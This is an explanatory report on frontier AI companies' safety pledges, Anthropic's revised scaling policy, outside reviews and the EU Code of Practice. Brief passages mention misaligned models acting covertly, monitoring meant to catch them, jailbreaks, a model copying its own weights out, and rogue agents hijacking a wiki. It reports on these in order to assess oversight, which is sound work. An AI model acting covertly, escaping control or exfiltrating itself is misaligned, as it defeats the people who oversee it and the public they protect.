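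Zhipu and the French company Mistral had still not published a framework more than two years after signing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 3, 2026. The promise to publish one had a deadline and did not depend on releasing a frontier model. That weakens any argument that companies trailing the leaders are exempt because the commitments define frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

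The companies had also promised more than a published document. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, concluded shortly after the deadline that most of the sixteen, including Meta, had missed at least one component. Later that year, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A framework that combined the best practices from each company would have scored 51 percent, so the companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by adopting one another's practices.

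The standard is demanding for such a young field, and a company's written policy can be better or worse than its practice. Still, the companies had promised in Seoul to define the level of risk they would not tolerate, and every one of them scored below 25 percent on doing so. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

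Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and advertised that it beat rival systems on common tests by "meaningful margins." Google did not publish a model card, the document in which it normally reports safety tests. Its head of product for Gemini said in early April that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run the safety tests. But according to TIME, Google had by then offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

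Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. Details of specific evaluations followed on April 28, 34 days after the release, and showed that the model had improved significantly at skills such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. Google mentioned outside testers without naming them. It later told TIME that they included the UK's AI Security Institute, which had received the model only after its release.

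In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories asked the company to treat any public access as deployment, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and name the testers of each model. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks.

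The complaint about lateness is weaker than it looks, because the Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before deployment and report their models' capabilities but sets no date for publishing the results. The White House pledge covered reports on major public releases, and Fortune (2025) judged that it almost certainly applied to the model. The complaint about outside testers has more support in the Seoul text. Signatories promised to explain how governments and others take part in assessing their models, and for months Google did not say whether the British institute had taken part.

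Google may well have done all the testing it promised, but it released the model before it could publish the results. Waiting would have delayed the release by about a month, while the model was ahead of its competitors'. That is a small sacrifice by the standards of AI safety, but the pledge was too loosely worded to require it.

Other signatories had similar lapses. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool and published none for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and still had no safety report for it in late August. Earlier, at the UK's Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let the British institute test models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not yet provided access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms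 make voluntary safety commitments*.

### The scorecards of 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues' evidence stops at the end of 2024, and public reporting seems to have worsened since. Stanford University (2025) found a general decline in its yearly index of how open AI developers are about their models. Among the six companies it has scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. OpenAI's first place on the White House pledges is therefore weak evidence of its later openness, although the Stanford index covers many subjects that the pledges do not.

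In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published safety grades that seven outside experts had given nine companies, based on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba received a D-, while xAI, Mistral and China's DeepSeek failed. Mistral signed the Seoul pledges but scored lower than Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign. Z.ai, which also signed, scored almost the same as Alibaba. A signature alone is evidently a poor guide to a company's safety practices.

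The experts also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. The four companies with the best grades are thus moving away from the most demanding Seoul pledge.

There are reasons to treat the grades with some caution. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies that publish their model weights and let customers add their own safety controls. The graders relied mostly on public documents and could not verify what companies told them. These objections don't affect the findings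 about missing frameworks and weakened pledges, which anyone can check against the companies' published policies.

### What the pledges changed

No company is publicly known to have held back a model because of either pledge. The nearest case is Anthropic's Mythos, which could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them without human help. The Future of Life Institute lists it among the models that companies judged too consequential to release without tight restrictions, but does not connect the decision to restrict it to the Seoul pledges. When Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department used its legal powers over exports to have it suspended within days. The lack of a known case is not conclusive, because a company might cancel a dangerous model in secret. But a company that held back a model to keep its word would have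 good reason to publicize it.

One reading of this record is that companies keep the promises that demand little of them. They advertised what their models could do, joined industry forums and published frameworks with vague thresholds, but few showed that they had secured their model weights or given governments inside information. The low score for rewarding reports of flaws is better evidence for this than the low score for security, because companies can keep security measures secret but have to tell researchers about rewards for them to work.

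Money does not explain the whole pattern, however. Large companies can easily afford to reward people who report flaws, and a basic safety framework costs very little to write, yet eight of the twenty Seoul signatories have not published a full one. Some companies may have been reluctant to invite criticism, and others may have found that they faced no consequences for ignoring the promise.

A more favorable reading is that the pledges created the frameworks, which lawmakers could then make binding. The timing partly supports this. Companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had one before the Seoul summit opened. The Seoul pledges can't have caused these earliest frameworks, though Google published its own only days before the summit and may have had it in mind.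 The rush of publications just before the February 2025 deadline is much harder to explain without the pledge. The pledge probably led Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several smaller developers to publish frameworks, at least sooner than they otherwise would have.

Those additions mattered for the law. Companies that sign the European code must give regulators a framework, and California argued for SB 53 on the grounds that frameworks were already industry practice, which would have been harder to argue with only three or four examples. The best-known companies already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so legislators might have required them anyway. The pledge more likely sped up these laws than made them possible.

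The two readings are compatible, because even an easily kept promise to publish a document can give legislators something to enforce later. The first is better supported as an account of what companies did while no law backed the pledges. The second fits the Seoul pledges better than the White House pledges, which did not require a framework and, for the leading companies, may mostly have described existing practice.

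## Company safety frameworks and the promise to pause

In September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic made its own version of the summit's most demanding pledge. Its Responsible Scaling Policy implied that the company would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026 and is not publicly known to have paused training because of it before then. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks, with their own exceptions that depend on what rivals do, but the history of Anthropic's policy is unusually well documented.

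### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Models at the time needed ASL-2. A more dangerous model, such as one that could help people make biological weapons, would need the stricter ASL-3. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards models at those levels would need.

The promise covered training as well as release. The October 2024 entry in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards."

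Anthropic later said it had expected its staff to build safeguards faster if a model could not launch without them, and other developers to copy the policy. It had also expected a model that crossed a threshold to give governments evidence that they needed to act. Anthropic doubted that one company could provide the safeguards needed at the highest capability levels, so the plan relied from the start on governments getting involved before models became that capable.

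The promise to pause was always partly conditional. From October 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

### The stricter safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, though it had not confirmed this. The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic had published its plans for the classifiers seven months earlier, along with plans to fix new jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) quickly and to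 require more than one person to approve access to model weights.

This is the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. The company says it developed the classifiers to comply, and the long preparation fits that account, although other pressures may have contributed. But Anthropic also says it could put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost. The episode shows that a promise can lead a company to build affordable safeguards on time, but not that Anthropic would have stopped training if they had been late.

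Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that was about to apply. ASL-3 had never covered theft by "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. The standard no longer covered an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service, for example, even one with no special skill at evading detection.

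Anthropic argued in the changelog that ASL-3 mainly guards against large numbers of ordinary users getting help with weapons. It reasoned that such users are more likely to succeed with a widely shared jailbreak than with stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. This is plausible for the threat it describes. The timing is harder to defend, because a requirement can't push a company to work faster if the company may remove it in the week before it takes effect. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because of its analysis or because its defenses against insiders weren't ready.

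Two earlier changes followed the same course. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise in March 2025, seven weeks before its first ASL-3 model would have made the ASL-4 tests due, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. In October 2024 it had also downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. Reaching the threshold would now lead to more testing and faster preparation but would no longer automatically require stricter safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that such abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not need ASL-3 safeguards.

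Each change has a reasonable technical justification, and some early requirements were probably badly designed. But the company discovered the flaws in these rules as the rules began to matter, and all three corrections reduced what it was required to do.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

When Anthropic published version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, it gave three practical reasons for the rewrite. One was that thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue convincingly that they are safe, but this doesn't prove that they are dangerous either. Anthropic supported a large trial involving laboratory work to get a better answer, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

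Governments had also acted slowly, and the political mood had moved toward competitiveness and economic growth. Finally, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

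Anthropic acknowledges that it would have been easier to keep the promise to pause and define ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could always comply. It rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the broader argument that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen," but it changed the policy because it considered the situation likely enough to prepare for.

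The race models partly support this argument, since a promise that binds only the leader can let a less careful rival win. But the argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than whichever company would overtake it. Every developer can believe that about itself, and if they all continue for that reason, none of them will pause.

The argument also applies best to safeguards that no company can build alone. Anthropic partly recognized this. Version 3 still commits the company, whatever its rivals do, to maintain or improve its protections at ASL-3, the level it has already reached, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

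### What took the place of the pause

For each capability threshold, Anthropic's policy now lists the steps the company plans to take regardless of its competitors. It separately lists what the company thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following alone.

The gap between the lists is widest for AI that can automate AI research. The industry list calls for a strong argument that even the most capable states could not steal the weights, that malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves do not have dangerous goals. Anthropic's own list consists mostly of work it will do. It will fund ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, test its models' behavior systematically,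 and look for jailbreaks in its own products. Anthropic could complete its own list and still be unable to make the argument on the industry list, in which case the old policy would have required it to stop.

A published roadmap turns some of this work into goals with dates. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it. The early record is good, though Anthropic both chose the goals and graded the results. By April 2026 the company had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed a harder goal in October, almost three months ahead of its target date. The goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would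 match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. In February the company had described this as a research problem and had only moderate confidence of success.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must produce a risk report explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It has to acknowledge significant risks even when it believes rivals' models would pose them anyway. If that belief plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. It also needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board. This is a real hurdle, though Mowshowitz notes, citing the company's share filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

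Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and receive a nearly complete text of the report. They may publish their disagreements, but the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

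Anthropic has revised version 3 four times, and version 3.4, from July 2026, was still in force in early December. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as one in April that let the Trust request an outside review and required it to approve the reviewers. Others weakened oversight, such as one to the rule that all staff with ordinary clearance must see the complete risk report. The company now has to show that report to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a lightly edited version.

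A revision in May is harder to classify. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help a team cause harm far beyond that of COVID-19. The revision makes the threshold harder to reach by requiring that the model be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need, but easier to reach by requiring only harm comparable to that of COVID-19.

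### What Anthropic still promises about its rivals

An appendix to the policy contains what remains of the promise to pause. It covers three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
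| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first promise is stronger than a typical release commitment because it also covers development. But it requires a delay only while Anthropic has a significant lead, and delaying shrinks that lead. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and counts a lead of more than two months as significant. If its rivals keep working, its duty to delay ends after two months, whether or not the safeguards are ready.

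The table doesn't cover a rival that has weak safeguards and is ahead or close behind, and in that case Anthropic has no duty to delay. The first two promises also require clear or strong evidence, so Anthropic has no duty to delay in uncertain cases either. Such evidence will often be missing because companies hide their most advanced models and much of their security. Anthropic acknowledges that it will frequently lack the information and have to use its judgment.

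Neither of the two promises to delay seems likely to apply at present. The first requires showing that no competitor will soon catch up, which is difficult when US frontier companies are, in Amodei's words, "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The second requires every relevant competitor to have strong safeguards, and the outside experts who graded nine companies in July 2026 gave none of them a grade above C+.

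These conditions may soon matter. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automating AI research, based on what it expects from future models. The company does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has reached the threshold, but calls this assessment uncertain. If Anthropic will "imminently" develop a model that does, whether the first situation applies depends only on how far behind its competitors are. Anthropic has said it is still evaluating the implications.

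The appendix also leaves Anthropic free to do more than it promises. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table does not cover, and version 3.1 made this clearer after readers found the wording ambiguous.

### The clauses of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires the company to have its safeguards in place unless an exception applies, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if the evidence triggers a duty to do so. OpenAI's exception applies when another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its requirements for that type of danger, but only after confirming what the rival has done and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger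 than the rival's.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have a looser clause. The company presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they do little for society unless all relevant developers adopt them. Its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. The clause does not specify how many others must do so, or require Google to announce when it is relying on the clause.

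OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the three on paper. A rumor about a rival's plans is not enough to trigger it, and the public would learn if OpenAI used it. Google's clause is the easiest to use quietly. Anthropic is the most open about how little it promises if a careless rival is close. Each company judges for itself whether its conditions are met.

### How standards could fall step by step

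Suppose three firms have safeguards that each deserve a score of 8 out of 10, and each firm's policy lets it match its least careful rival. No firm can inspect another's safeguards, and each scores its rivals one point lower than they deserve. The firms then revise their policies in turn.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A revises | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| B revises | 7 | 6 | 8 |
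| C revises | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| A revises again | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Firm A thinks its rivals score 7 on safety and matches them. Firm B sees A's new level as 6 and matches that, and so on. After four revisions the safest firm scores 6, although no firm was careless at the start or meant to be less careful than its rivals.

A safety margin can prevent this. Suppose each firm must stay one point above its least careful rival, as OpenAI's clause requires in a general way. Firm A sees its rivals at 7 and has to remain at 8, so nobody moves. But if firms underrate each other by two points, they fall to 7, 6 and 5 just as before. The margin has to be at least as large as the firms' errors in judging one another. OpenAI's clause doesn't say how much stronger its safeguards must be.

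Outside inspection reduces the errors. If independent evaluators had access to all three firms and published comparable scores, each firm in the example would see that its rivals were at 8 and would have no reason to move. The US companies could arrange this more easily with one another than with Chinese developers.

Inspection would not be enough if a fourth firm actually released an equally capable model with safeguards at 3. A clause like OpenAI's could then let the other three fall to just above 3. OpenAI tries to limit this by requiring that the change not meaningfully raise overall risk. But each firm can argue that its own reduction adds little risk now that a more dangerous model is available, and three such reductions can add up to a large increase in risk. Anthropic would have no duty to match anyone in this situation, because its second promise applies only if every competitor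 is well protected. One careless firm releases Anthropic from it, even if the other two still have excellent safeguards.

Only a minimum that no firm can lower holds in every version of the example. A legal minimum of 6 would stop the decline at 6 and, if it also covered the fourth firm, would prevent that firm from releasing its model at 3. Laws like California's, which enforce each company's own framework, don't set such a minimum because the company can rewrite its framework. Anthropic's promise to keep its ASL-3 protections regardless of competitors is a voluntary minimum, but it covers only one type of danger and the company could revise it too.

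Competitor clauses can also raise standards. If a rival develops a better safeguard that takes few resources to copy, Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to catch up. Amodei describes another way standards can rise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This seems most likely to work for practices that are less of a burden than losing talented staff, and a long pause in training would be a far greater burden than most.

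### Critics and defenders

The strongest complaint about version 3 is that people had understood the earlier versions as binding. Anthropic's staff had described them that way. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, defended such policies in *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right* in October 2023. As late as May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called the original "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Someone who took a job at Anthropic, or argued against regulation, because of that commitment had good reason to feel misled.

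Amodei's account of recruiting makes this complaint more serious. If responsible practices attract talented people, then for more than two years Anthropic's promise to pause may have helped it recruit. It withdrew the promise before having to act on it. Other companies can learn from this that they can benefit from a strong promise early and drop it later.

Defenders reply that changing the policy openly was better than breaching it silently. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it published the new text and its reasons before reaching the levels whose requirements it thought it could not meet. If it had kept the old wording and quietly stretched the definitions, it would have looked more faithful to the policy but given the public less accurate information. Defenders also consider the new policy more credible because Anthropic might actually keep the promises in it.

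The defenders are right that honesty helps, because rivals, employees and governments can plan better if they know that Anthropic will not necessarily stop alone. A legislator who was relying on the company's promise also has a clearer reason to pass a law. But the company goes ahead with training whether it changes the promise openly or breaks it silently. Openness protects the public only if someone responds to it, and Anthropic itself cites the slowness of governments as one reason for the change.

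Criticism of the company has since spread beyond the policy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic during 2026, some because they thought it had pushed the industry toward AI that improves itself. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, traces much of the disagreement to how hard people think it is to make AI safe. People who believe careful work by a responsible company can do it will find much to admire in Anthropic, but its approach will seem insufficient to those who think the problem is far harder.

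### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

Risk reports and outside reviews are supposed to provide some of the discipline that the promise to pause once did. METR's review of the August 2026 report is a useful test of whether they do. The review covered the risk that Anthropic's models cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend, a problem known as misalignment.

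Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests its case on several claims. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that undetected severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, given Anthropic's testing and its experience with earlier models. It also argues that monitoring and other controls might stop a model that did try to cause harm. Anthropic is less confident about this last claim. It considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had pervasive misalignment that the company had failed to detect.

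METR published its assessment on October 20, 2026. Its best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. It based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, METR also believed that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

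This matters more than the agreement on the overall level of risk. If models are safe because they can't yet do great harm unnoticed, each more capable model weakens the case for their safety, and better safeguards have to compensate. The old policy would have required a developer whose safeguards weren't ready to stop before training such a model, whereas the new one requires it to explain in a risk report why it is going ahead.

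The review also shows what outsiders can contribute, since a reader of the public report could not have known that the missing examples made the monitoring look worse. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing the review, which was not yet automatically required because the company had not concluded that any of its models crossed the research threshold. METR published a second review, of the section on AI research, in November.

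One weakness of this arrangement is that reviews are slow. METR's October review appeared about three months after the date the risk report describes. Twenty days after the review, Anthropic published its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2. A review that takes three months can improve the next report, but will often come too late to affect decisions about the models in the current one.

### A pause that the policy did not require

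On November 30, 2026, nine months after dropping the promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had decided the next generation needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

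According to Nolan, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It also began testing a 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop later ones, although Amodei wants legislation to require perhaps 60 to 90 days.

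Anthropic gave up six weeks of a lead that rarely exceeds a few months, without any promise from its rivals. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read its share filing as ruling out such a step. The delay is therefore evidence that competition does not make a short unilateral pause impossible. It may have hurt Anthropic less than it appears. The company's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors did not treat the delay as a serious setback. Anthropic had gone public 11 days before, when critics were questioning its commitment to safety, and had much to gain from showing restraint.

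The episode is weaker evidence for the safety code itself. The appendix on competitors does not seem to have required the delay, since Anthropic has rivals close behind it. The company paused using discretion it had kept for itself, and it can resume on the same basis. Amodei still opposes a general halt to AI development, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable," partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic says it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, whereas the 2023 policy would have required an extension if safeguards were inadequate.

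## The European Union's Code of Practice

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because it had written the promise itself. A company that signs the European Union's code of practice still sets its own danger thresholds, but it cannot rewrite the code, and the law behind it carries large fines. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce that law against any developer that sells in Europe, wherever it is based.

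### How an optional code gains force

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The heaviest duties apply to "models with systemic risk," roughly the most advanced ones, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used to train them. Their providers must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

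The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, and the code supplies it. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. CSET describes the benefit of signing as a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume a company that follows the code also complies with the law. But the code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance," so the Commission can still find against a signatory.

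In guidelines cited by Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission promises more trust to companies that sign the code and warns others to expect more requests for information. Signatories also expected smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The US administration criticized these incentives and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

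### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Many of the others are small developers with no model advanced enough to fall under the Safety and Security chapter, one of the code's three.

xAI signed only that chapter. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright, which are the subjects of the other two. According to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company explained that it supports AI safety. Meta refused to sign anything. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

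No major Chinese developer has signed the code. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are absent, as is Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul pledges. Not signing matters less here than it did in Seoul, because the AI Act covers every company that puts a model on the EU market. But the Commission has to work out for itself whether a non-signatory is meeting its duties, and it starts with less information.

### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

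A signatory begins by writing a safety framework. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the framework to divide each major risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the company's model has not reached. It must describe the safeguards each tier would need and estimate when the company will reach the next tier. The framework must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people. The company gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

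The company then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests are weak, people get around its safeguards, or the model's abilities improve after the assessment. If the risk is too high, the company may not keep developing, releasing or using the model until it has added safeguards and reassessed the risk.

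As written, this rule is stricter than the current policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It covers development as well as release, and it makes no exception for a company with careless rivals. Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause in February 2026 while still a signatory to the code, which contains a similar promise.

The code is loose because it lets each company define acceptable risk. A company that thinks its rivals will create the same danger anyway could try to build that belief into its criteria. But it would have to convince the AI Office that the resulting risk is acceptable, which is harder than showing that its model is no riskier than a competitor's.

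One duty, security, does depend on what competitors release. Signatories must protect their models from insiders and from outside groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing the weaker model. But a single open release of a very capable model, for example by a Chinese developer, would end the duty for every weaker model.

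The company must send its results to the AI Office in a model report by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risk acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It includes at least five random samples from each relevant test, so that officials can see how the model behaved as well as its scores. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company may submit a short interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later. Google took 34 days to publish the details of its tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would have been too slow under this rule. But the rule covers what the AI Office receives, and the public may see only a summary.

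Outside evaluators normally take part in the tests before release. A company that uses none must show that it qualifies for an exception, such as the one for models no more dangerous than one already assessed as safe. After release, the company generally has to give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it usually cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. But the company writes the criteria for selecting evaluators, so it has some room to choose undemanding ones.

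When something goes wrong, the deadline for the first report depends on the type of harm.

| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model that copies its own weights out of storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

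Updates are due at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. The reporting period starts only when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) describes an incident that remained secret for weeks. The incident led members of the European Parliament to urge the AI Office to use its new powers instead of relying on companies to report themselves.

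### Internal deployment

The duties start at different stages of a model's life.

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release |
| Quick evaluations at points the company chooses | During development and after release |
| Protection of the model's weights | During development and after release |
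| Decision on whether the risk is acceptable | Before proceeding with development, release or use |
| Full risk assessment | Before release, and again after major changes |
| Model report | By release, with later updates |
| Access for outside evaluators to monitor the model | After release |

The code defines "use" to include a company's use of its own model, so its rule on acceptable risk covers internal deployment. But a company that uses its best model only internally never has to complete the full assessment or submit a model report for it. The AI Office might learn something about the unreleased model from the company's report on a released one, because that report must describe the company's plans for the next six months, including any use of other AI models to carry them out.

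The code also can't extend the law that backs it, and the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act still covers many internal uses. On its reading, a general-purpose model comes under the Act once a company builds it into a working system, even one for its own staff. A separate exemption for models that serve only scientific research is narrow. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house fall outside the Act.

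Location matters too, because the Act applies when someone uses a system or its outputs in the EU. If a company gives an unreleased model to programmers in its Paris office, it probably has duties under this reading. If staff in California use the same model only to design experiments, the company can argue much more convincingly that it has no duties. The second use would matter most if AI began to speed up AI research.

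### Reviews and deadlines against the pace of releases

The code requires a company to assess and report on every new flagship model, so the faster it releases them, the more often it must do this work. This makes the code's fixed intervals less important. The company must also review its framework at least every 12 months and update the report on its most capable model at least every six months. If it released a flagship every six weeks, it could release eight or nine models between framework reviews and about four between report updates, but each would still need its own assessment and report.

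The AI Office is more likely to fall behind. If five companies kept up this pace, it would receive about 43 reports a year, or one every eight or nine days. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 employees in July 2026. If a company used the whole extension of 15 business days, officials would have the full report for only three weeks before the company replaced the model described in it. The Act does not require the office to approve a model before release, so a backlog would not delay releases, and models would reach the public before officials had read about them.

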